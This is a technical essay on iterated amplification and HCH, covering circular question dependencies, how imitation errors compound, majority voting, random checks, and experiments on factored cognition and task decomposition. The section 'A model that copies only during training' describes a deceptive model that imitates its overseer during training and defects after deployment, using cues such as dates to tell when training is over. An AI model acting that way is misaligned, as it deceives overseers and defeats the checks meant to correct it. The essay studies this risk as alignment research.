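A commenter under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that an algorithm can exist without being useful in practice. For example, the task of reading a number, ignoring it and printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is in P, because a program with the proof written into it runs in constant time. But anyone who wanted to write that program would first need the proof.

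If the question "Which transit design is better?" has an answer, that answer is computable, because either a program that prints "the first" or one that prints "the second" is correct. An H who gives the right answer without consulting anybody creates no cycle and satisfies local correctness. The question can therefore be answered without a cycle in principle, but this doesn't help the city find out which design is better.

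The claim is useful when H knows a procedure that is too long to carry out alone, such as counting a million coins or playing chess by trying every line. H has no procedure for the transit designs. Another commenter found these proofs less compelling as a guide to practice because they work by simulating Turing machines, which isn't how the commenter expected amplification to be used. Hubinger also read the results modestly, calling them something like analogies that help us see how powerful the methods are in theory.

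### When neither question is smaller

Shah was mainly worried about questions outside computation, and he said he probably should have given an example that wasn't arithmetic. There are many such examples, because claims about the world often support each other.

Suppose Ann says that Bob is honest, and Bob says that Ann is honest. To decide whether to believe Ann, H asks M whether Bob is honest, and to decide whether to believe Bob, H asks M whether Ann is honest. Neither question is smaller than the other. If H believes anyone an honest person vouches for, M can answer that both are honest or that neither is, and either pair of answers is a fixed point.

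H can break the circle by asking one question about the pair. Suppose that each person is honest with probability 1/2, independently, and that a dishonest person vouches for anybody while an honest one tells the truth. Since they vouch for each other, they can't be one honest and one dishonest, because the honest one would have denounced the other. They are equally likely to be both honest or both dishonest, so their vouching gives H no reason to trust either more than before. Now H checks something outside the circle, such as whether a camera shows Bob where he said he was. If a dishonest Bob would get this right half the time, a match makes it twice as likely that both are honest as that both are dishonest, which raises the probability that both are honest to 2/3.

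The same move removes the cycles from any finite dependency graph by merging each group of questions that depend on each other in a circle into a single question. The new graph is acyclic, because if two merged groups still depended on each other, they would have been one group. But H now has to answer for the whole group at once. With twenty witnesses, each honest or dishonest, there are about a million combinations. H can delegate them case by case ("suppose the first witness is honest"), which is also acyclic, but each extra witness doubles the work.

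To know how warm a bath is, H needs to know whether the thermometer is accurate, which depends on whether mercury expands evenly as it warms. To test this, H would measure the mercury in baths of known temperature, but H knows those temperatures from a thermometer.

H can easily avoid part of this circle. Melting ice always brings the mercury to the same mark, and anyone can see that without knowing any temperatures. Boiling water at a fixed pressure gives another mark. H has no similar observation for the temperatures in between. H can put 50 degrees halfway between the marks, but that assumes the mercury expands evenly. An alcohol thermometer with the same two marks will give slightly different readings in between, so the two liquids can't both expand evenly, but H can't tell from this which one expands unevenly.

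H could remove the cycle by dating the questions, so that this year's theory depends on last year's instruments, and those depend on the theory of the year before. But whether the answers improve still depends on whether each generation of instruments corrects more error than it inherits, as with the cycles that converge by contraction. If H simply assumes that the first thermometer was accurate, the later answers rest on a guess.

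Some forecasts depend on other people's forecasts. Builders will put up homes near a new station if they expect frequent trains, and the operator will run frequent trains if it expects the homes. Their expectations would prove correct if both expect homes and frequent trains, or if both expect empty fields and an hourly service.

In this case H can follow the Turing machine example and ask about the world one month at a time. What the operator announces in March depends on what the builders had applied to build by February, and so on back to today, which H can look up. The builders' expectations don't create a cycle, because what they expect in February is a fact about February with causes in January. This gets harder if the builders read M's forecasts. But to answer a question about trains, H now has to ask what particular people will be thinking each month. H would also need rules that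 nobody has for getting from one month to the next.

An acyclic order exists in all three cases, but in two of them, following it requires an answer that H can only guess. Shah's objection seems strongest to me as the claim that H can nearly always remove a cycle, but often only by replacing it with a guess, which violates local correctness instead of finite rank.

### Leaning towards the simpler case

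The commenter who thought correctness would "creep up" from short lists to long ones required only that H find the forward calculation more convincing than its rivals, not that there be a strict order. We can work out how much more convincing it has to be.

Suppose H wants the sum of the first k numbers in a list. H can ask M for the sum of the first k−1 and add the last number. Or H can ask for the sum of the first k+1 numbers and subtract one, which is equally valid and goes the wrong way. Let H take a weighted average of the two results, with weight w on the forward calculation. If $e_k$ is the error in M's answer for k numbers, the error after the next round is

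$$e_k' = w\,e_{k-1} + (1-w)\,e_{k+1}.$$

H reads a single number without help, so $e_1$ is 0 from the first round on. Only the forward calculation applies to the longest list.

With lists of up to four numbers, the errors are eventually multiplied by $\sqrt{1-w^2}$ per round on average. If w is 0.9, they lose more than half their size each round. If w is 0.5, they lose 13%, and if w is 0.1, only half a percent. They still go to zero in every case, even though the graph is full of cycles. Any positive weight on the forward calculation is enough for this, as long as the lists have a maximum length.

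If lists can have any length, whether the errors vanish depends on how much H relies on the shorter list. They still vanish when w is 1/2 or more, provided the starting errors don't grow without limit as the lists get longer. But if w is 0.4 and M starts with an error of 9 on every list, the error settles at 3 for lists of two numbers and at about 8.8 for lists of ten. The reason can be seen by following H's sources at random, moving to a shorter list with probability w and to a longer one otherwise. The more likely this walk is to end at the single number, the smaller the remaining error. When w is below 1/2, the walk may never get there.

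So the commenter had a good point. H doesn't need to be sure which question is simpler, but does need at least a modest preference in the right direction. In the thermometer example, H has some preference, because melting ice is a better place to start than a theory of expansion. In the Ann and Bob example, H has no preference until the camera provides a reason for one. If H consistently prefers the wrong direction, errors persist.

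### A size that has to fall

Designers could also try to enforce an order from outside, for example by giving every question a whole number as its size and allowing H to ask only smaller questions. H has to answer questions of size 0 alone. Whole numbers can't decrease forever, so this rules out both cycles and endless chains. A simple program can check H's compliance without needing to understand the questions.

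A question's size must depend only on the question, like the length of a list or the step number of a machine. If it also depends on who is asking, it is just a depth budget, and the recursion again ends in a guess.

A strict size rule also forbids some of the best subquestions. Suppose H has to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 99. It helps to ask for the sum of the first n odd numbers for any n. That sum is n², so the answer is 50² = 2,500. The general question covers infinitely many cases and is larger by most measures, but it is easier to answer. People often make progress by asking for more than they need, and a size rule blocks this unless its author anticipated the case.

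For everyday questions, someone has to assign each question a size. H could ask M which of two questions is smaller, but this comparison is itself a question that needs a size, and judging how hard a question is may take the same knowledge as answering it.

### Handing down the questions already asked

According to one comment under *AI safety via market making*, short circular arguments arise in HCH because people lower in the tree don't know what the people above them were asked. The obvious fix is to include with each question the list of questions above it, and forbid H from asking any of those again.

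This means that no chain can contain the same question twice. Whoever gets "What is 2 × 100?" can see that it came from 100 + 100, and may decide to count the sum out instead of turning it back into an addition. This is an improvement on a depth budget, from which the person learns only that time is running out. If the person can't count that far, they still have to guess and pass the guess back up, as before.

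The rule catches only exact repeats, unless H can recognise a reworded question. H could ask for "the sum of a hundred and a hundred" and continue the cycle. Endless chains of questions are also possible, because a question can be worded in unlimited ways.

The list also requires more computation. M has to treat the same question with two different lists as two different questions, since H may answer them differently. Ten questions that can all lead to each other become 5,120 combinations of a question and the set of questions above it, or nearly 10 million if the order of the list matters. M therefore loses much of the benefit of reusing answers. And because H has to read the list, chains can't be longer than H can read. By the argument about short chains, this limit reduces the power of weak HCH from EXP to PSPACE.

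### Refusing to answer

A less strict version lets H ask any question, but returns "circular" instead of an answer when a question recurs anywhere among its own subquestions. A false answer then can't be supported only by itself. M can't detect the repetition on its own, because it answers each question immediately, without access to the chain of questions that led to it. The list of those questions therefore has to be passed along in this version too.

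If a question is refused as circular in one context, M should not learn that refusal as its general answer, because the question may be answerable in another. Suppose H answers 100 + 100 by asking for 2 × 100, counting out the sum if that doesn't help, and answers 2 × 100 only by asking for 100 + 100. Starting from 2 × 100 gives 200, because H counts when answering 100 + 100. Starting from 100 + 100 also gives 200, but only after 2 × 100 is refused as circular. If M learned that refusal as its general answer to 2 × 100, it would no longer answer 200 when starting from that question. Refusing circular questions also rules out harmless cycles, such as the one between ridership and train frequency, where repeatedly estimating each from the other leads to the right numbers.

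We can get most of the benefit without any list. Suppose $M_0$ answers "don't know" to every question, and H never answers falsely when every reply H receives is either correct or "don't know". Then H gives no false answers in the first round, so $M_1$ gives none, and the same holds in every later round, whether or not there are cycles. If local correctness also holds, every question of finite rank still gets its correct answer by the round given in the convergence proof, because that proof works from any starting model.

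H avoids the matching errors 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8 because M at first answers "don't know" when H tries to check one against the other. H then counts on its fingers and gets both answers right. If H can only turn 100 + 100 and 2 × 100 into each other, M answers "don't know" to both indefinitely, which is better than wrongly answering 150. This resembles how Kripke leaves ungrounded sentences without a truth value.

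This is hard for H, who has to admit ignorance even when tempted to guess. M may also answer "don't know" to most of the city's questions about the tram line. And the guarantee holds only while the copying is exact. If M mistakenly answers 150 for 2 × 100 even once, H will repeat it as the answer to 100 + 100, and the false number can keep circulating.

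## What happens when the model imitates imperfectly

Because no neural network copies exactly, M will get some answers wrong even when the questions form no cycle and H makes no mistakes. H will then use those wrong answers to work out others. The harm depends on how many subquestions H asks and how many levels deep they go.

### How copying mistakes add up

Suppose that M fails to learn H's answer with probability at most ε each time, and that H asks at most b subquestions about any question. Write e(k) for the highest probability that M is wrong about a question of rank k or less, after at least k+1 rounds. If M is wrong, then either M miscopied H's answer or H got a wrong reply to at least one of the b subquestions. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

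$$e(k) \le \varepsilon + b\,e(k-1).$$

A question of rank 0 has no subquestions, so e(0) ≤ ε. Working upwards from there gives

$$e(k) \le (1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^k)\,\varepsilon,$$

which for b = 2 is $(2^{k+1}-1)\,\varepsilon$.

When H counts 64 coins by halving the list, the full list has rank 6 and breaks down into 127 questions. The bound adds ε for each question, for a total of 127ε. If M miscopies one answer in a thousand, the count for the full list is wrong at most 12.7% of the time. To keep the error below 1% for a million coins, M could miscopy at most one answer in 200 million.

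Removing one coin at a time produces only 64 questions and a bound of 6.4%, but training then takes 64 rounds instead of seven.

The bound doesn't grow with further training, because H answers every question again in each round and the new answers replace old mistakes. But if questions form a cycle, as when 100 + 100 and 2 × 100 depend only on each other, the model can permanently lose the right answer in any round. With ε at 0.1%, the right answer has about a 50% chance of lasting 700 rounds.

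### Why a model can do better than the bound

A wrong reply from M doesn't always make H's answer wrong. If M counts one head too many in one half of the list and one too few in the other, the total is still right. If M overstates a tram line's maintenance cost by 2%, the cheaper design will usually still look cheaper. Suppose a wrong reply makes H's answer wrong with probability c. Then bc replaces b in the recursion. If bc is below 1, the error stays below ε/(1 − bc) however deep the questions go. With two subquestions and c = 0.4, this bound is five times ε, or 0.5%.

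The recursion also counts a subquestion every time it comes up. In the Turing machine example, a question about step 20 involves only 441 different questions, so counting each one once gives a bound of 441ε.

The most important reason is that M may learn a general rule, whereas the recursion treats M as a table in which each entry has its own chance of being wrong. For example, a network that has learned to count heads can answer correctly for a list even if H's answer for that list was wrong.

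*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* has some evidence for this. The researchers trained models to add longer and longer numbers using the models' own answers, and replaced some of those answers with wrong ones after 5 or 20 rounds. Accuracy collapsed only when the share of wrong answers was large enough, and the models tolerated a larger share after 20 rounds than after 5. The models also memorised many of their own past mistakes and got those sums wrong more and more often, but they could still go on to longer sums.

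Mistakes that resembled the models' own, such as a missing digit or a digit off by one, did more harm than random numbers, presumably because a network can learn a regular mistake as part of the rule.

### When training penalises the right answer

A commenter in the 2020 thread raised a related objection to Hubinger's inductive argument for his own scheme. If M gives the correct answer only some of the time, it has probably made a mistake somewhere in a long recursion, so training may reward a wrong answer. The commenter thought a useful result would guarantee a reasonable training signal for some class of problems, without assuming that all the smaller questions have already been answered correctly.

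The objection applies to amplification too. H's count of 1,024 coins depends on 2,046 other answers. If M has a 0.1% chance of miscopying each answer, independently of the others, there is only a 13% chance that all of them are right.

What M learns from H's answers then depends on the kind of mistakes. If each mistake makes a count one too high or one too low with equal probability, some cancel out. H gives the true total about 30% of the time, and the totals just above and below it about 21% of the time each. The true total is still the most common answer, so a model that learns the most likely answer will be right.

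But suppose M sometimes misses a coin, so that each mistake makes a count one too low. H's most common answer is then two below the truth, which H gives 27% of the time, while H gives the true total only 13% of the time. A model that always gave the true total would fit H's answers worse than one that subtracted two. The objection is therefore much more serious when mistakes tend in one direction.

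### Voting and shared mistakes

One remedy is for H to ask each subquestion three times and take the majority answer. If each attempt is wrong with probability p, independently, the majority is wrong with probability at most

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

Taking the majority vote of three answers with independent errors reduces an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. Engineers use the same idea in hardware. Lyons analysed a design in which three identical modules feed a voting circuit, so that the system still works if one module fails.

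Lyons assumed that the voting circuit never fails. Schulman describes what happens if it does, a problem that John von Neumann had studied. If each input is right more often than not, but the circuit gives the wrong output at least one time in six, the result is always less reliable than the inputs.

In amplification, M can still miscopy H's answer after H has counted the votes correctly. With three independent attempts at each subquestion, the recursion becomes

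$$e(k) \le \varepsilon + 3b\,e(k-1)^2.$$

For b = 2 and ε = 0.1%, the error never rises above 0.101%, whether there are 64 coins or a million. More generally, with b = 2, the error stays below 2ε at every depth if ε is less than about 4%. H needs three times as many replies for each training example, but this factor of three doesn't multiply from level to level, because M answers each subquestion directly.

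Voting would solve most of the problem if the attempts were independent, but copies of one model learned from the same data and share many of their mistakes. If M always gives the same answer to the same question, asking three times is no better than asking once. Suppose M is wrong 1% of the time, and half of its errors are on questions that every copy gets wrong. A vote among three copies then reduces the error rate only to about 0.51%. On a question with two possible answers that each copy gets wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 65%.

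Training separate models makes their mistakes less alike. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* trained five models from different random starting points and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. When the models multiplied five-digit numbers by six-digit numbers, they were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the kept answers were right. The second figure leaves out the problems on which too few models agreed. If those problems are hard in a particular way, the models never practise them.

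### A million steps with voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried voting on a very long chain of steps. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

For each move, the researchers gave a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, the general strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks. The model had to give the next move and the new positions. The researchers passed these on to the next call, so a single mistake could ruin every later step.

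They sampled answers to each step until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong step to about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle to about 0.1%. Without voting, you would expect about a thousand mistakes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

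Meyerson and colleagues also had to deal with shared mistakes. They discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because either problem suggested that the model had become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. Discarding the badly formatted and overlong answers barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

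One step still took 18 votes. The right move was to take disk 2 from the top of the third peg. In the wrong answers, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of that peg, for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. If the model had made this mistake more often than it read the peg correctly, voting would probably have chosen the wrong move.

The experiment resembles H's part of amplification more than M's. The model followed a given strategy one small step at a time, and the researchers didn't train it to give the final position directly. They also knew every correct move in advance, so they could measure the error rate and choose the number of votes before they began. The result is good evidence that voting can keep a very long chain correct when each step is easy, but not that a model can learn to copy the results.

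A smaller test in the same paper uses a tree of subquestions more like H's. The model split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, solved them and combined the results, using votes to choose the split and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This test involved no training either.

### When good answers differ

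A program can count votes when the answers are numbers or puzzle moves, but H can't simply pick the most common comparison of the transit designs, because two good comparisons will hardly ever match word for word.

Christiano calls the more general problem reliability amplification. *Universality and security amplification* describes it as combining several agents that probably behave well into a group that does so more reliably. If each copy goes wrong only once in a million days, two copies are very unlikely to go wrong on the same day, so the others have a chance to correct the bad one.

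Christiano proposed that three copies of the model discuss a question and each suggest an answer. Each copy then votes for every answer it approves of, and the group chooses at random among those with the most votes. If one copy is bad, the result depends on whether the other two can recognise each other's answers as good. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies can't tell which answers are good, the group still chooses the bad one 1% of the time.

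Open-ended answers cause other difficulties. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others may persuade them. Discussion also takes time that each copy could have spent on its own answer. And if the question is part of a longer plan, choosing one copy's first step may commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands.

Christiano thought some version of this was probably possible. He treated questions that most copies get wrong as a separate problem, called security amplification, because adding more copies makes the group's answers to them worse.

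### Checking subquestions at random

Hubinger suggested in the thread that training could sometimes expand a subquestion instead of accepting M's answer. For example, when H asks for a tram line's maintenance cost, a second H might work out the answer with M's help. If the result differs from M's reply, M has probably miscopied something, and training can concentrate on that kind of question. Hubinger added that one could choose the subquestions that seem most useful to expand.

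Random checks are good at finding common mistakes. If M miscopies 1% of its answers, 300 checks will find at least one mistake with 95% probability. But counting a million coins without voting may require M to miscopy fewer than one answer in 200 million, and to be 95% confident that it does, you would need about 600 million checks without finding a mistake.

These checks compare M with Amp(M), so they test how well M imitates Amp(M), not whether its answers are true. False answers that support each other in a cycle would pass every check.

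### Subquestions that training misses

An average error rate can also understate how often M errs on the questions H asks. Suppose M gets 0.1% of its training questions wrong, and all these mistakes are on one kind of question that makes up 1% of the training set. M then gets one in ten questions of that kind wrong. If H asks such a question at almost every step, ε in the recursion is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

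Christiano and colleagues point out that the choice of training questions also affects how a model divides its limited capacity among them. Their permutation task used 2 to 63 steps, and they gave each of its five levels of difficulty an equal share of the questions. Choosing the number of steps uniformly would have made more than half the questions the hardest kind, with 32 steps or more, and only about 3% the easiest kind, with two or three steps. The extra practice on the easiest questions is worthwhile because every harder answer depends on them.

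Designers have no ready-made list of subquestions for real questions, but they could build one from records of what H asks. The 2018 system saved every subquestion and reply, so designers could add those subquestions to the training set, record what H asks when answering them, and repeat the process with the new subquestions. If H's questions have finite rank, each chain of subquestions eventually ends, though the list could still change during training as M's replies change.

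### Repeated training on a model's own answers

Amplification trains M on answers that M helped to produce, so small errors or biases might compound. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler version of this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. "Idempotent" means that repeating something has no further effect.

The researchers first trained language models to show one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or hostility to people. They then repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the original model on the outputs of the most recently trained one. Another language model scored each trait out of 100, and the researchers counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above its starting level.

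Most traits stayed about the same or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. When they trained on chat answers, small changes to the setup could stop a trait from growing. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that started from 24 examples, but nearly disappeared when the researchers used 26. They repeated one of the runs where it had grown ten times with different random choices, and the trait didn't grow in any of the repeats. When traits did grow, the models usually became less coherent, and one ended up replying almost entirely in emojis.

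The study's setup is like amplification with an H who only repeats M's reply. With perfect copying, every model would be a fixed point, so it makes sense that most traits stayed the same or slowly faded through copying errors. The result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that imitation alone doesn't usually strengthen a bias, but it also shows that imitation doesn't reliably remove one. The study measured traits rather than whether answers were correct, and no human broke questions down or brought in facts.

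Traits did grow reliably under a different method, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The researchers always favoured the newest model's answers over the original model's, and kept training the same model from cycle to cycle. This is closer to training for approval than to imitation. The growth mostly disappeared when they started each cycle from the original model. Christiano and colleagues also kept training the same model when they ran amplification, so their method lacks the protection of restarting, although M learns only to imitate.

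The experiments in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* resemble amplification in another way, since the models moved from easy problems to harder ones and had to get the answers right. In ordinary addition without filtering, errors built up over a few rounds until accuracy collapsed, which the researchers call an "error avalanche". When they dropped suspiciously short answers, accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits.

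But these models used no subquestions, and their old answers stayed in the training data permanently. In the 2018 version of amplification, M trained on each answer about ten times before the system removed it. The system would therefore eventually remove a mistaken answer about maintenance costs, and H could give a better one the next time the question came up.

### A model that copies only during training

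M could also copy H accurately throughout training and behave differently afterwards. *AI safety via market making* discusses this danger for debate, where a model that cares about rewards beyond the current debate might "act deceptively during training in order to defect during deployment".

For example, suppose training happens to produce an M whose goal is to have a particular contractor build the tram line. If M's answers favour that contractor during training, they will differ from H's, and training will change M. M can avoid this by copying H until training ends. When the planners later ask which design is better, M can recommend whichever one the contractor would build.

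Hubinger's remedy is to train for myopia, meaning that M should optimize only the answer it is giving now. He argues that imitative amplification also needs myopia because M's replies affect the answers from H that M then has to predict. A model that looks ahead could choose replies that make H's answers easier to predict. For example, it might answer that every line costs nothing to maintain, so that H's total is always just the construction cost.

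Exact copying rules out this second kind of behaviour, because it would require M to miscopy H's answers about maintenance. But M could still copy H exactly during training and answer differently afterwards. The convergence proof shows what M answers after a given number of training rounds, and treats M as a fixed table with one answer to each question. A real model may also receive clues about whether training is over, such as a date or a new kind of request, and may change its answer to the same question because of them. An honest M and an M that favours the contractor could give identical answers in every training round, and the proof would apply equally to both.

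Voting wouldn't help either, since copies of the same model could all change their answers at once. Checking M's answers during training would reveal nothing wrong. Hubinger therefore proposes that an overseer inspect the model's internal workings for signs that it is planning beyond the current answer. Without a reliable way to do this, the planners could discover the change only by continuing to check M's answers after training, and by then they might already have acted on some of them.

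## Whether the human's own steps lead to the truth

If M copies H exactly, during and after training, and no question depends on itself, training settles on one set of answers. Whether those answers are true depends on H's own steps. The proof assumes local correctness, meaning that H answers correctly whenever every reply H receives is correct. In the 2018 experiments, the people who wrote H knew how to solve the problems, so they could make sure H was locally correct, but nobody can do that for the choice between two transit designs.

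### Two wrong totals

Suppose a city wants to know whether a tram or a busway will cost less over 30 years. H looks up what each costs to build and to maintain for a year, multiplies the yearly figure by 30, adds the construction cost, and compares the totals. M answers the subquestions at each stage. The tram costs 300 million to build and 5 million a year to maintain, while the busway costs 180 million to build and 10 million a year to maintain.

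| In millions | Tram | Busway |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 300 | 180 |
| Upkeep for 30 years | 150 | 300 |
| True total | 450 | 480 |
| Total if H misreads the busway's yearly upkeep as 8 | 450 | 420 |
| Total if H counts new vehicles twice | 510 | 500 |

If H misreads the 10 as an 8, M learns the 8 in the first round, 240 million over 30 years in the second, and a total of 420 million in the third. In the fourth round it learns that the busway is cheaper, which is false. More training does not correct this error, and M would reach the same answer from any starting model.

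In the last row, H reads every figure correctly but also asks M what it will cost to replace worn-out vehicles. M answers 60 million for the tram and 20 million for the busway, and H adds these to the totals. The upkeep figures already include new vehicles, so H counts that cost twice and picks the wrong design, even though all of M's replies were true.

The double counting is harder to find than the misreading. Anyone who compared M's answers about upkeep with the city's accounts would notice the 8, but would find nothing wrong with the figures that H counted twice. A second H who repeated the work would also count them twice, so voting and random comparisons of M with Amp(M) wouldn't help. Those methods catch occasional slips, but not systematic mistakes, which recur everywhere because the same H works on every question.

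### Two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is the hope that small steps like these can be good enough for hard questions. For amplification, the hypothesis is that HCH answers every question correctly. This follows from the convergence proof if the decompositions H actually uses have finite rank and satisfy local correctness.

For debate, it says that every question has a tree of claims supporting the correct answer, and that the judge can verify every claim at the bottom of the tree. Each claim above the bottom rests on simpler claims and on the claim that they jointly imply it, so the combining steps need verifying too.

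The debate version only needs a good tree to exist, because a debater finds it, whereas in HCH, H has to find it. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime. A debater can answer no and point out that 83 × 97 = 8,051, which H can check by multiplying. In HCH, H isn't given the factor 83. But H can ask M whether any number from 2 to 45 divides 8,051, and whether any number from 46 to 89 does, and the people below can keep halving the ranges until each contains a single number.

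That decomposition has no cycles and every step is easy, but it tries every candidate factor. If the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, the debater's argument still fits on a page, while a tree of $10^{30}$ people could search only a negligible part of the range.

A writer who tried to make both versions precise doubted the one for HCH, because people find better decompositions as they learn a subject, and everyone in the tree starts afresh. A reader replied that brute force shouldn't count against HCH. With perfect copying, about a hundred rounds are enough to imitate a tree of $10^{30}$ people, and a group that size can use strategies no individual would consider. This is a good reply for problems where H can recognise a solution on sight, but it doesn't help H judge whether a line of reasoning about passengers is sound.

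### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell a true conclusion from a false one. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built the best case for it, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert chose other quotes to rebut each step.

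Each participant saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true, given the evidence shown. Some judged a subclaim from the quotes, and others judged the main claim, assuming all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments in all. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which had about four steps each, the best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones.

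The researchers chose those settings after seeing the data, which makes the result look better than it is. Under the settings, a step effectively fails if its most sceptical judge rated it below 23%. When the researchers instead used the median judgment and required 75%, only 55% of their verdicts were right, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. They call the method brittle because judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

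The experiment also didn't show that more decomposition helps. The best settings were right 69% of the time with arguments that had subclaims, and 65% of the time with simpler arguments that went straight from quotes to the main claim. The researchers don't treat this difference as significant.

Some of the failures clearly violate local correctness. In one, the false claim was that a film is about high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The quotes were genuine, but the critic meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered over the review (one character is a college graduate, for example), so the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quote.

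In another argument, the subclaims were that a review discusses a film's political statements and expresses excitement that the film is spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the critic was glad the political statements were reaching the world. This doesn't follow from the subclaims, and the critic was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap in the reasoning, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes and no quote could show that something was missing.

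Ought examined the errors under a more moderate setting, where nine false claims had passed and twelve true claims had failed. In eight of the nine arguments for false claims, judges had overlooked missing evidence, and in eight a single step was too complex. Half of the twelve true claims failed because the evidence was too indirect for a small argument. For example, a critic may praise a film over two paragraphs without saying in any one sentence that it is good.

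The experiment covers only part of H's job, because experts who had read the whole review did the decomposing. It is therefore closer to a test of the debate version of the hypothesis than of the HCH version. The experts also worked for Ought and chose claims that suited small arguments. If judges have trouble under those conditions, H can't be counted on to do well with a hundred-page design for a tram line. The researchers thought they could reduce the errors with larger trees, better instructions and training for the judges, and rebuttals that contain explanations as well as quotes, but they hadn't tried these changes.

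### Steps whose conclusion the judge already believes

Participants in the film experiment had no prior opinion about the claims, but on average they still rated most steps as more likely true than false, including steps towards false conclusions. Taking a majority vote can't correct this bias towards "true" if most voters share it.

People's opinions can bias their judgment of even a small step. In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) gave people one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence, each made up of a claim and a reason. These are about as small as steps can get. In the first experiment, people's beliefs didn't predict how well they told sound arguments from unsound ones, but they were more likely to call an argument sound if they believed its claim.

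*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes three more experiments, on political topics. The article reports that in the first, whether an argument agreed with a person's beliefs affected their rating roughly three times as much as the argument's quality did. The result was the same when people rated the arguments before stating their beliefs.

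Dividing an argument into small steps doesn't remove this bias, because H can have opinions about the conclusion of a small step. An H who dislikes trams could accept slightly weak reasons against them at every level. Hiding the original question from the people lower in the tree might help a little, but they would still have views about noise, cars and taxes.

### Passing a program from hand to hand

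Ought also tried relay programming. A participant worked for a few minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs, and left notes for the next participant, who continued from there. (Accounts give the turns as five or ten minutes.)

A critic of the approach later passed on one participant's account that the exercise went badly. In that account, people spent their turns catching up on the notes and repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Another account is more favourable. It describes a problem about primes that needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

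The relay was harder than amplification in one way, because each person had to understand a growing pile of notes, while H asks a question and gets an answer. The trial was also short, and the strangers in it had little time to develop a way of working. One commenter predicted beforehand that ten-minute turns would make a hard problem take at least fifty times as long, and expected half-hour turns to go much better. The failure is evidence that people don't divide up work well without practice. We can learn little from it about false answers, because Project Euler problems have definite solutions that a program can find.

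### Language models that divide up the work

Researchers have had more success with language models, mostly on tasks that divide naturally. In 2021, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) reports in its review of earlier research that this method made summaries better and more coherent. The method also lets people judge a single step without reading the book.

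The structure has no cycles, because each summary depends only on shorter stretches of text. But a step can still lose something important. If a detective story mentions a muddy boot in chapter two, a good summary of that chapter may leave it out. Nobody summarising later chapters can put it back, even if everyone summarises their own text reasonably well.

Reppert and colleagues at Ought had language models answer questions about scientific papers. "Iterated" here means that a programmer repeatedly improves how a question is split into steps, and the model doesn't train on the results. To find out what placebo a medical trial used, the programmer might have the model find the relevant section, then extract the answer. The programmer runs this on papers with known answers, looks for the step that fails, and splits or rewrites it. For example, the model might need to list the paper's experiments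 first and then ask about each one.

Repairing the programs raised accuracy on papers that hadn't been used to develop them. Compared with simpler programs that used less decomposition, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for placebos, from 53% to 70% for whether patients kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing research. So people can find good decompositions for real questions. But they knew what to repair because they had the right answers, and an H who works on questions with unknown answers can't find mistakes that way.

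The review also cites Press and colleagues, who found that even when a model could answer every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. They called this the compositionality gap. The model answered the full question directly, without seeing its answers to the subquestions, so the gap isn't quite a failure rate for local correctness. The gap narrowed when the model first wrote out follow-up questions and answered them.

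*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves the decomposition to the model. The model gets a long text as a variable in a programming environment, rather than reading it directly, and writes code to search it, split it and call other models on the pieces. At recursion depth 0, it can use code but not call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths those models can make their own calls. The scores below are out of 100, with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls.

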